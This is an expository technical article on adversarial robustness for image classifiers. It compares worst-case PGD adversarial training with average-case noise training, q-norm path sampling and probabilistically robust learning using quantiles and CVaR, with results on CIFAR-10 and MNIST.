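# Training against a distribution of attacks instead of the worst attack

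## What changes when training averages over attacks instead of facing the worst one?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models withstand inputs altered to cause mistakes. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers. A classifier is a function h with adjustable parameters θ (millions in a typical neural network) that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". A loss function measures the error in the model's answer relative to the true label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

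In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel images it had classified correctly, even if it performed very well on new photographs. Such a change is called a perturbation, δ, and the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation set Δ contains every change an attacker may make. A common choice of Δ lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, written as 8/255. For a fixed input and label, the loss depends only on the perturbation and is written ℓ(δ).

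### Adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations. For each training example, an inner step looks for the perturbation in Δ with the highest loss. An outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at that perturbation. If the outer step could push the highest loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model. The maximum is attractive because the defender needs no theory about which attacks are likely.

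For a deep network, though, the loss is a bumpy function of δ with many separate peaks, and the inner step has to settle for an approximate search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in Δ and computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. It moves each value by a fixed step in that direction, puts any value that has left the permitted range back at the edge, and repeats. One step in symbols:

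δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(δ)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into Δ. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a range of 8, then trained the network on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a search such as PGD has altered them, so it depends on which search the tester ran. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3% and gave it 45.8% adversarial accuracy under a 20-step PGD search.

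### The case for something weaker

An eight-point loss of clean accuracy is large if attacks are rare, and nearly a decade of work has reduced the loss without eliminating it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% adversarial accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. When adversarially trained models are paired with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, the mean gap in clean accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points across the four benchmarks. About half of those pairings use architectures that are only similar, but exact matches alone still give gaps of 4 to 14 points.

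Some of this comes directly from losing clean accuracy while gaining robust accuracy, or the reverse. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained one architecture repeatedly, varying how much clean loss the training would tolerate. The strictest setting gave 93.0% accuracy on clean images and 1.5% under PGD, and the most lenient gave 82.1% and 51.7%. Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric reason. An ordinary classifier only has to get each image on the right side of its boundary, but a robust one has to do so for a whole box of perturbed images, which takes a more complicated boundary and so a larger network. Under PGD training, their smallest networks gave every image the same label.

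The inner search is also slow, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that going through the CIFAR-10 training images once took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 seconds with PGD training.

Even after this search, the trainer still does not have the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and kept finding local maxima with similar loss values. That is decent evidence that higher maxima are hard to reach by following gradients, though it cannot exclude isolated ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified defences, points out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and so provides no guarantee. The gap can be large. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy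 Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a single model keeps 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD search but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

Training against the worst attack can also require more data. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that some families of classifiers can be learned from a finite number of examples in the ordinary sense, but that no finite number is enough in the worst-case sense. Those proofs use specially constructed families and don't show that the same is true of photographs. But *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 experiments that also suggest robustness takes more data. Robustness rose with the size of the model and of the dataset, which the experimenters had to enlarge with synthetic images. It levelled off near 90%,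 partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

Robey and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the fact that the maximum does not depend on how rare a perturbation is. A harmful region that fills a billionth of Δ counts as much as one that fills half of it. They cite evidence that the harmful regions tend to be small, and argue that a model trained on the maximum overcompensates for rare events. How rare these events are depends on what produces the perturbations, because camera noise will seldom land in a tiny region, while someone running PGD is searching for it.

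### The plain average

The obvious alternative is to weigh perturbations by how likely they are. The defender picks a probability distribution μ over Δ, the prior over attacks (uniform over the box, for instance), and replaces the maximum by an expectation. Side by side, with E(x,y) for the average over labelled examples:

Worst case: minimise over θ the value of E(x,y) [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(δ) ]

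Average case: minimise over θ the value of E(x,y) [ expected value of ℓ(δ) for δ drawn from μ ]

Only the inner operation changes, from a maximum to an average, so the trainer no longer has to search for the worst attack. The trainer draws a random perturbation, adds it to the image and takes an ordinary training step. Over many steps, the random draws average out to the right objective. This is noise augmentation, a technique at least thirty years old, and in the *PRBench* timings it took the same 3 seconds as ordinary training.

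Training on random noise also does almost nothing against an attacker who searches. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 model of Zhang and colleagues has 94.17% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) shows the same split in loss on the MNIST handwritten digits. Under random perturbations, the noise-trained model has a lower average loss than a PGD-trained model, 0.032 against 0.039. Under a PGD attack, its loss is 7.363, against 0.270 for the PGD-trained model. Training did lower the average loss, as intended, but that average barely reflects the loss under searched attacks.

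High-dimensional geometry explains how a classifier can withstand random perturbations yet fail against much smaller worst-case ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier on inputs with d values, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful one to change the label. The shortest harmful perturbation lies entirely along the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two labels. A random one spreads its length over all d directions, so only about 1/√d of its length lies along that direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. The result carries over to neural networks where the boundary curves gently enough, and the paper's measurements fit the prediction well.

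By the same theorem, a limited search is enough to undo this protection. If the attacker is confined to a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions but can search freely inside it, the factor falls to √100, or 10. A change ten times as large as an imperceptible one may still be hard to see.

A toy example makes the arithmetic plain. Take one input, and suppose that the loss is 0.1 on 99% of perturbations under the prior and 10 on the remaining 1%. With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the true label a probability of about 90%; a loss of 10 means less than one in twenty thousand. The mean is

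0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199

and the maximum is 10. A trainer who looks at the mean sees a model in fairly good shape, and one who looks at the maximum sees a disaster. Now shrink the bad region from one perturbation in a hundred to one in a million. The mean drops to almost exactly 0.1, leaving training with hardly any reason to repair what remains, and the maximum is still 10.

### Measuring robustness to most perturbations

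Adversarial accuracy cannot register the difference between those two versions of the toy input. In both, a successful search finds a failure, and the input counts as lost. Probabilistic robustness can. For a single input it is the probability that the prediction stays correct when the perturbation comes from the prior:

PR(x) = probability that h(x + δ) = y, for δ drawn from μ

If the toy model is right where its loss is 0.1 and wrong where its loss is 10, then PR(x) = 0.99.

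To turn this into a score for a whole test set, Robey and colleagues fix a tolerance ρ and count the inputs that meet it. Their ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of test inputs for which the model labels at least a fraction 1 − ρ of sampled perturbations correctly. The toy input passes at ρ = 0.05 and, just barely, at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.001 it fails. Three of the CIFAR-10 models in their experiments show how far the measures can diverge (all figures in per cent):

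| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |

The PGD-trained model trails by three points when the tolerance ρ is one perturbation in ten, but leads by three when ρ is one in a hundred. A claim that a method is "more probabilistically robust" therefore means little without ρ. It also means little without the prior μ, because both measures depend on μ.

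The two papers also count different test images, so their headline figures can't be compared directly. Robey and colleagues count all test images, including those the model gets wrong before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues count only the images the model labels correctly without perturbation, because they see no value in a wrong answer that resists perturbation. Their PGD-trained model therefore has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.01%, which looks far better than the 82.32% in the table. Multiplying 98.01% by that model's clean accuracy of 83.83% gives about 82.2%, so the two papers agree almost exactly about PGD training.

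### Between the mean and the maximum

Because the plain average fails so badly against searched attacks, the two main proposals keep the prior μ but summarise the loss under it by a quantity between the mean and the maximum. Rice and colleagues use the q-norm, a power mean that gives high losses more weight as q grows. Robey and colleagues use a quantile, the level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations, and approximate it in training with the mean loss over the worst tail. For the toy input, either summary can fall anywhere from near the bottom of the range to the top, depending on q or ρ.

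Rice and colleagues suspect that people have always wanted robustness somewhere between the average and the worst case. One of their arguments doesn't depend on that preference. If the prior over perturbations is Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the original image, where no classifier could be expected to work, so the maximum loss is not a useful target. The mean loss is still well defined, but random Gaussian draws are rarely good attacks. A measure that gives more weight to high losses while still discounting improbable ones is a sensible training target.

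Other fields relaxed worst-case requirements long ago. In operations research, robust optimisation requires a condition to hold in every case, while chance constraints, a technique from the late 1950s, require it to hold with a stated probability, say 99%. In computer science, a similar approach is called smoothed analysis. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) describes it as a game in which an adversary chooses any input and nature then perturbs it slightly at random. An algorithm's score is its expected performance under the adversary's worst choice. The best-known success of smoothed analysis concerns the simplex method, which routinely solves planning problems with millions of variables but takes exponential time on a few contrived ones. Worst-case analysis ranks simplex below the ellipsoid method, which is not competitive in practice. Smoothed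 analysis explains simplex's good record, because a little random noise moves an input away from the contrived cases.

Robey and colleagues cite both traditions as precedents. The parallel with smoothed analysis is loose because the order of moves differs. In smoothed analysis, noise is added after the adversary chooses an input, so the adversary cannot keep the input at a rare bad point. In training against a prior, the defender assumes the attack is drawn at random, but a real attacker can pick δ directly. Roughgarden calls it "rather paranoid" to assume inputs selected to defeat the algorithm, but he makes an exception for security applications.

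## How does the q-norm proposal of Rice et al. work?

Rice and colleagues raise the loss at each perturbation to a power q, average over the prior, and take the q-th root to get back to the original scale:

q-norm loss = ( expected value of ℓ(δ)^q for δ drawn from μ )^(1/q)

The formula gives one value for each labelled example, and training minimises the ordinary average of these values over all examples. So q affects the balance among attacks on the same image but not the balance among images. The q-norm is unrelated to the norms used to describe the shape of Δ, and it works with any perturbation set.

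At q = 1 the power and the root do nothing, and the formula is the average loss. As q grows, the value climbs towards the maximum, for a reason that will matter again later. Suppose the loss is at least M on a region with probability p. The expected q-th power is then at least p × M^q, so the q-norm loss is at least

M × p^(1/q)

For any p above zero, p^(1/q) approaches 1 as q grows. The limit of the q-norm is therefore at least as high as any loss that the model incurs with positive probability, and it never exceeds the maximum loss. Robey and colleagues point out that bad perturbations don't affect the limit if their total probability is exactly zero. This makes no difference with a uniform prior and a loss that varies smoothly, because a high loss at one point means nearly as high a loss all around it.

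For the toy input, with a loss of 0.1 almost everywhere and 10 in a small bad region, the values are:

| q | Bad region is 1 in 100 | Bad region is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 1000 | 9.95 | 9.86 |

The gradient of the q-norm loss is a weighted sum of the gradients at individual perturbations, with weights proportional to ℓ(δ)^(q−1). At q = 2, a perturbation in the toy input's bad region gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one. At q = 10 it gets 10^18 times the weight, so even a very rare failure can dominate the training update.

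### Why random draws are not enough

Naive sampling estimates a q-norm by drawing perturbations from the prior, averaging the q-th powers of their losses and taking the q-th root. This works well at q = 1. At large q, nearly all of the average comes from rare perturbations with a high loss, and the sample may not contain any. For example, the toy input whose bad region has a probability of one in a million has a q-norm of 8.7 at q = 100. But 2,000 random draws have only a 0.2% chance of hitting that region, and if they all miss it, the estimate is 0.1.

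At large q, the naive estimate is close to the highest loss in the sample. With 500 draws and q = 1000, it must lie within 1% of that loss, because 500^(−1/1000) is 0.994. Naive sampling therefore becomes an attack by random guessing, which is weak on an image with thousands of pixel values.

### Path sampling

The expected q-th power of the loss is a normalising constant, the number that a density must be divided by to make its total probability 1. Physicists and statisticians have worked on estimating such constants for decades. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, brought several of the physicists' methods to statisticians, including path sampling, a more flexible form of thermodynamic integration. Path sampling estimates a difficult constant by starting from a distribution whose constant is known and adding up the changes along a path to the target distribution.

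Rice and colleagues use a path that begins at the prior and leans further and further towards high losses. For each t between 0 and q, they define the density

p(δ | t) = ℓ(δ)^t × μ(δ) / z(t)

where z(t) is the normalising constant, equal to the expected value of ℓ(δ)^t under the prior. At t = 0 the density is the prior itself and z(0) = 1. At the other end, z(q)^(1/q) is the q-norm loss. What remains is to find how z(t) changes in between.

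Differentiating ℓ(δ)^t with respect to t produces ℓ(δ)^t × log ℓ(δ). The derivative of log z(t) is the derivative of z(t) divided by z(t), and that division turns the result into an average under p(δ | t):

d/dt log z(t) = expected value of log ℓ(δ) for δ drawn from p(δ | t)

Integrate both sides from 0 to q. Since log z(0) = 0, the left side becomes log z(q). Dividing by q then gives

log(q-norm loss) = (1/q) × ∫ from 0 to q of [ expected value of log ℓ(δ) for δ drawn from p(δ | t) ] dt

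The right side is an average of log ℓ(δ), with t spread evenly between 0 and q and δ drawn from the density for that t. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. The whole procedure therefore comes down to choosing m evenly spaced values of t from 0 to q, drawing one perturbation for each, and computing

estimate = ( ℓ(δ₁) × ℓ(δ₂) × … × ℓ(δₘ) )^(1/m)

The power q has vanished from the estimate itself and survives only in the choice of distributions.

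The toy input with a bad region of one in a hundred shows why this works. At t = 0, only 1% of draws land in the bad region. At t = 1, the two regions are about equally likely, since 0.01 × 10 is close to 0.99 × 0.1, and as t rises a little further, nearly every draw lands in the bad region. For q = 10, the losses are therefore 0.1 along about the first tenth of the path and 10 along the rest. Their geometric mean is 0.1^0.1 × 10^0.9, or 6.3, which matches the exact value in the table.

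### Drawing the perturbations

The estimate converges to the right value as m grows, provided that the perturbations come from p(δ | t). Drawing them is hard because z(t) is unknown. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods solve this by moving a single point δ through Δ under rules that make it visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its probability. The Metropolis algorithm, the oldest of these methods, proposes a random step and accepts it if the new point has a higher density. Otherwise it accepts the step with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, and δ stays where it is if the step is rejected. The algorithm can run without z(t) because z(t) cancels in the ratio.

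Random steps explore a space of 3,072 pixel values very slowly, so where the loss has a gradient, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats δ as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape in which high-density points lie low. It gives the ball a random momentum v, drawn from a Gaussian with variance σ², and then follows the motion in short "leapfrog" steps. With a uniform prior, one step is:

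v ← v + (α/2) × t × ∇log ℓ(δ)

δ ← δ + α × v / σ²

v ← v + (α/2) × t × ∇log ℓ(δ)

Each run of L steps ends with an accept-or-reject test like the one in the Metropolis algorithm. Exact motion would conserve the ball's total energy and always pass, so the test only corrects for the error of moving in finite steps. At t = 0 the gradient term disappears and δ drifts freely through the box. As t rises, the push towards higher loss gets stronger, and the motion begins to resemble PGD with added noise. Robey uses a related sampler to draw perturbations in proportion to the loss, which corresponds to t = 1 when the prior is uniform.

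When a step would push a pixel's change past the edge of the box, Rice and colleagues reflect it back inside. If the limit is 0.03 and the change would reach 0.034, the sampler sets it to 0.026 and reverses that pixel's momentum, repeating the reflection if necessary. Moving the value back to the edge, as PGD does, would concentrate probability on the boundary.

Some theory supports the preference for gradients. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) cites preliminary results that even simple Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samplers converge at a geometric rate for a much larger class of distributions than random-walk Metropolis does. But such results concern long runs, and a chain of a few hundred steps on a neural network's bumpy loss may miss whole peaks. The image problems also have far more dimensions than Gelman and Meng's two original empirical examples of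 path sampling, which had between 17 and 70.

### What the measurements found

Rice and colleagues compared the two estimators on CIFAR-10 with a uniform prior over changes of at most 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is slightly less than 8/255. They gave each method 500 steps per image: 500 random draws for naive sampling, 50 path samples of ten leapfrog steps each, and ten restarts of a 50-step PGD attack. A leapfrog step costs more than a random draw because it needs a gradient. The figures are average losses over test images:

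| Model's training | Estimator | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Naive | 0.453 | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 | 18.142 |
| Ordinary | Path | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | Naive | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 14.240 |
| Random noise | Path | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | Naive | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 1.411 |
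| PGD | Path | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

For the ordinary model at q = 1000, naive sampling gives a loss of 1.216, path sampling 4.991 and PGD 18.142. At a loss of 1.216, a model gives the true label a probability of 30%. At 4.991 the probability is below 1%, and at 18.142 it is about one in 75 million.

Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. This is reasonable here because naive sampling errs low on average, and a short chain that starts at a random perturbation probably does too, since it lags behind the distribution it should follow. More random draws don't seem to help much. When Rice and colleagues ran both estimators for up to 5,000 steps on one batch of images, the estimates agreed at q = 1 but quickly moved apart at q = 100.

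The choice of estimator can reverse a comparison between models. With naive sampling, the noise-trained model does better than the PGD-trained one at every q in the table, though only barely at q = 1000. With path sampling, the noise-trained model is still better at q = 1 and q = 10, but its loss is twice that of the PGD-trained model at q = 100 and four times as high at q = 1000. The PGD-trained model's loss rises only from 0.733 to 0.796 across the whole range. One would hope for such a flat profile from adversarial training, but the model also has the highest average loss of the three.

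A second experiment used changes for which Rice and colleagues had no gradient: horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10%, and crops of up to four pixels in each direction. They replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Metropolis sampling, taking 20 steps at each value of t and keeping the last. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary model's loss at q = 1000 was 3.865 by naive sampling and 4.889 by path sampling, against a maximum of 5.625. Both methods used 500 samples, but path sampling took 20 steps per sample and so evaluated the network about 20 times as often, which may explain some of its advantage. The maximum is only the highest loss found by the Metropolis chain, so the true maximum could be higher. Naive sampling gets much closer to the maximum here than it does with pixel changes, presumably because 500 random draws cover a space of five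 parameters fairly well.

### Training with the q-norm

Rice and colleagues also trained models to minimise the estimates, mainly on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. To keep the comparison even, naive training used 50 random draws per image, and path training used 25 samples of two leapfrog steps each. These are the losses of the finished models, with path-sampling estimates in the q columns:

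| Training objective | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| Random noise (q = 1) | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| Naive, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Naive, q = 1000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
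| Path, q = 1000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
| PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

The model trained with path sampling at q = 1000 is the best of the q-norm models in every column. It beats the PGD-trained model when evaluated at q = 1 and, narrowly, at q = 10, but does worse from q = 100 upwards. Under a PGD attack, its loss is six times that of the PGD-trained model but less than a quarter of the noise-trained model's. So, at least on MNIST, q-norm training can produce a model between the noise-trained and PGD-trained ones.

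Other rows fit the theory less neatly. The model trained at q = 1000 did best even on the plain average, which noise training minimises directly, though one would expect a model to do best at the q it was trained on. At q = 10, path training did worse than naive training on its own objective, 0.075 against 0.058, so the more elaborate sampler helped only at larger q. Naive training at q = 100 and at q = 1000 gave almost identical models. With 50 draws, both objectives come within 4% of the highest loss in the sample, so both amount to training on the worst of 50 random perturbations.

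The method is hard to use on CIFAR-10 because it requires so much computation. Training on MNIST already takes 50 gradient steps per image before each update, and a larger dataset needs more samples for a usable estimate. The step size and σ² also need careful tuning. Rice and colleagues found CIFAR-10 training promising but difficult, and left open how best to estimate the objective during training. Robey and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 model with this method, and its accuracy under PGD was only 3.24%.

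### How large q has to be

Even at q = 1000, the path-sampling estimate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model is little more than a quarter of the PGD loss. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, but the bound M × p^(1/q) suggests the gap would be large even without it.

If the loss outside the bad region is negligible, the q-norm is about M × p^(1/q). It reaches half of the maximum M at q = log₂(1/p), and nine-tenths at about 6.6 times that value. For p = 10⁻⁶, these values of q are about 20 and 131, so q = 1000 seems more than large enough by this standard.

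In an image, however, p can be far smaller than one in a million. Suppose an attack works whenever the change to each pixel value lies in the correct half of its range. This is a loose condition on any single value, but all d values have to meet it at once, so p = 2^(−d), which is about 10^(−925) for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At q = 1000 the factor p^(1/q) is 0.12, and reaching half of the maximum takes q = 3,072. An image with ten times as many values would need a q ten times as large. In general, q has to grow with the logarithm of 1/p, which can grow in proportion to the dimension.

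The geometry that protects a linear classifier from random noise also protects it from perturbations drawn at random from a ball. Robey and colleagues prove that a slice containing a fixed share of the ball's volume begins at a distance from the centre proportional to 1/√d, where d is the dimension. The harmful region of a linear classifier would begin at a fixed distance, so its share of the volume shrinks towards zero as d grows.

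The measured losses allow a rough calculation in the other direction. Suppose that a typical image has a q-norm loss of 4.991 at q = 1000 and a PGD loss of 18.142. Perturbations at least as harmful as the PGD attack can then fill at most (4.991/18.142)^1000 of the box, or about 10^(−560). This fraction is less extreme than it looks, because restricting every pixel value to two-thirds of its range would already leave only about 10^(−541) of the box.

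The ordinary models in the three experiments follow the same pattern. At q = 1000, path sampling reaches 87% of the highest loss found with five transformation parameters, 38% with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 28% with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The models and perturbation sizes also differ between the experiments, so dimension may not fully explain the pattern.

### What q means

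The same q can therefore be strict on a small problem and lenient on a large one. This supports an objection from Robey and colleagues that q is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. A defender can decide to tolerate failure on one perturbation in a hundred, but would find it much harder to justify choosing q = 100 over q = 300. They also object that calculating the q-norm during training takes too much computation, and the CIFAR-10 experience supports this.

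Although q means little on its own, q and the measured loss together limit how often the model can fail, which partly answers the first objection. Under cross-entropy, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.693, because the true label's probability is at most one half when the model is wrong. If an image's q-norm loss at q = 10 is 0.35, the model gets at most (0.35/0.693)^10 of the perturbations wrong, or about one in a thousand. This bound holds for the true q-norm, but sampling only estimates it, and the estimate may be too low.

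Rice and colleagues argue for the q-norm mainly as a way to measure robustness, alongside the average and the worst case. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) also read the proposal as work on evaluating robustness, not on whether a model can learn it. The unclear meaning of q matters less for measurement, since one can test two models on the same images over a range of q and see where their order changes. The noise-trained model loses its lead over the PGD-trained one between q = 10 and q = 100 on CIFAR-10, and before q = 10 on MNIST.

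## How does probabilistically robust learning ignore the rarest attacks?

A defender who cannot justify a choice of q may still be able to say what share of failures is acceptable. Robey and colleagues build their method, probabilistically robust learning (PRL), around that share, the tolerance ρ. The idea is simplest with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under this loss, worst-case training counts an example as failed if any perturbation in Δ causes a mistake. PRL changes "any" to "more than a fraction ρ":

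Worst case: the example fails if h(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in Δ

PRL: the example fails if h(x + δ) ≠ y with probability above ρ, for δ drawn from μ

The share of examples that fail the PRL condition is one minus ProbAcc(ρ), so the measure and the training goal match exactly.

Under this definition, a model can misclassify the unperturbed image and still have zero loss if it classifies nearly all of the altered versions correctly. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point this out in *It begins with a boundary*, explaining that the unperturbed image is only one point among many. They draw a classifier for two data points in which a thin spike of one class's region reaches the other class's point. The classifier mislabels that point, yet its PRL loss is zero. The best classifiers under PRL therefore need not lie between those of ordinary and adversarial training, although such interpolation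 was one of the main reasons for proposing the method.

Bungert and colleagues repair the definition by also counting an example as failed when the model mislabels the unperturbed input. The new objective is the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for correctly labelled points that have too much of the wrong class nearby. The spike is too thin to trigger the penalty, but the ordinary error rate now counts the mislabelled point. Robey and colleagues' experiments show no obvious sign of the problem. If such spikes were common, ProbAcc could exceed clean accuracy, but it never does in their results.

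### From the maximum to a quantile

The 0-1 loss is no use for training a network, because a small change in θ usually changes no answers and so gives no gradient. To extend the idea to cross-entropy, Robey and colleagues first write the maximum as the solution of a small optimisation problem:

maximum loss = the smallest u such that ℓ(δ) ≤ u for every δ in Δ

They then relax the constraint, so that it has to hold for most perturbations instead of all of them:

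ρ-quantile loss = the smallest u such that ℓ(δ) ≤ u with probability at least 1 − ρ

Robey and colleagues call this the ρ-essential supremum, and it is called value at risk in finance. At ρ = 0 it equals the maximum, except that it ignores perturbations whose total probability is zero. As ρ grows, it either falls or stays the same.

The toy input has a loss of 10 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. Its quantile loss is 0.1 at ρ = 0.05 and 10 at ρ = 0.005, and no ρ gives a value in between. At ρ = 0.05, the quantile loss ignores the worst 5% of perturbations, which include all the high-loss ones, so it would still be 0.1 if their loss were 1,000.

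If an image's ρ-quantile loss is below 0.693, the model labels at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its altered versions correctly, because a wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693. Unlike q, the tolerance ρ also means the same thing in any number of dimensions, so ρ = 0.01 is always one perturbation in a hundred. But the earlier example attack, which needs every pixel change to lie in the correct half of its range, has a probability of about 10^(−925) on a CIFAR-10 image, so no tolerance that anyone could test would be small enough to include it.

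The meaning of a very small tolerance also depends heavily on the prior. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. In PRL the defender chooses the prior and so knows its tails exactly, but this doesn't help if the perturbations in actual use come from a different distribution.

### The claim about ρ = 1/2

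Robey and colleagues want the quantile to range from the worst-case loss to the average loss. At ρ = 1/2, the quantile is the median loss, which need not equal the average. They state that ρ = 1/2 recovers average-case training if the prior is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian distributions are, but this is wrong in general because a symmetric distribution of perturbations need not produce a symmetric distribution of losses.

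The toy input is a counterexample, since its median loss is 0.1 and its mean loss is 0.199 whatever the shape of the prior. The two also differ in a case where the prior is explicitly symmetric. If δ is a single number, uniform between −1 and 1, and the loss is δ², the mean loss is 1/3 and the median is 1/4. With a symmetric prior, the mean and median are equal if the loss is linear in δ, because the losses are then symmetric too, but cross-entropy on a neural network is not linear in δ.

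Robey's 2024 thesis repeats the derivation without this claim and adds that the quantile objective does not approach the average as ρ approaches 1. Both versions say the mismatch does not matter in practice, because the useful values of ρ are close to zero and the algorithm minimises a different quantity that does reach the average.

### Why training uses the mean of the tail

The quantile is a poor training target. Its gradient comes only from perturbations whose loss is right at the threshold, so nearly all of the sampled losses contribute nothing to it. The quantile can also have several separate minima even when the loss at each perturbation has only one. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the prior has two equally likely perturbations with losses |θ − 1| and |θ + 1|. At ρ = 1/2 the quantile can ignore either perturbation, so it equals the smaller of the two losses. Its graph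 is W-shaped, with minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1.

Operations researchers met the same difficulties with chance constraints. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, explain that random simulation may be the only way to check such a constraint, but it takes too much computation when the tolerance is small. Even simple linear problems can have a non-convex set of solutions. One solution is to sample many cases and require the condition to hold in all of them, but the number of samples grows with both 1/ρ and the number of adjustable quantities. For 200 such quantities and a tolerance of 1%, the bound they quote requires 285,063 samples, and a neural network has millions of parameters to adjust.

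The usual substitute is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. CVaR is never lower than the quantile, because every loss it averages is at least that high. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) introduced a way to minimise the CVaR of an investment portfolio and calculate the quantile at the same time.

Their formula follows from a short argument. Take a level u that the loss should rarely exceed, and any threshold c below it. The ratio

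max(ℓ(δ) − c, 0) / (u − c)

is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever the loss exceeds u. Its average under the prior is therefore at least as large as the probability that the loss exceeds u. If the average is at most ρ, so is the probability. Rearranging, this works for any u that satisfies

u ≥ c + (1/ρ) × expected value of max(ℓ(δ) − c, 0)

The best guarantee comes from the c that makes the right side smallest, and the result is CVaR:

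CVaR at ρ = minimum over c of [ c + (1/ρ) × expected value of max(ℓ(δ) − c, 0) ]

The expression in brackets changes at a rate of 1 − (1/ρ) × (probability that the loss exceeds c) as c rises. The expression stops falling when a fraction ρ of perturbations have losses above c, so the best c is the ρ-quantile loss.

CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound that this argument can produce. The argument replaces a step, which is 0 up to u and 1 above it, with a ramp that starts at c and reaches 1 at u. Any other convex curve that never decreases and stays above the step would also give a valid bound, but Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that every such curve lies on or above some ramp, so none gives a tighter one.

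Here ρ denotes the share of perturbations in the tail, so a smaller ρ makes both the quantile and CVaR stricter. Robey and colleagues label CVaR by 1 − ρ instead, so their CVaR with subscript 0.95 is CVaR at ρ = 0.05.

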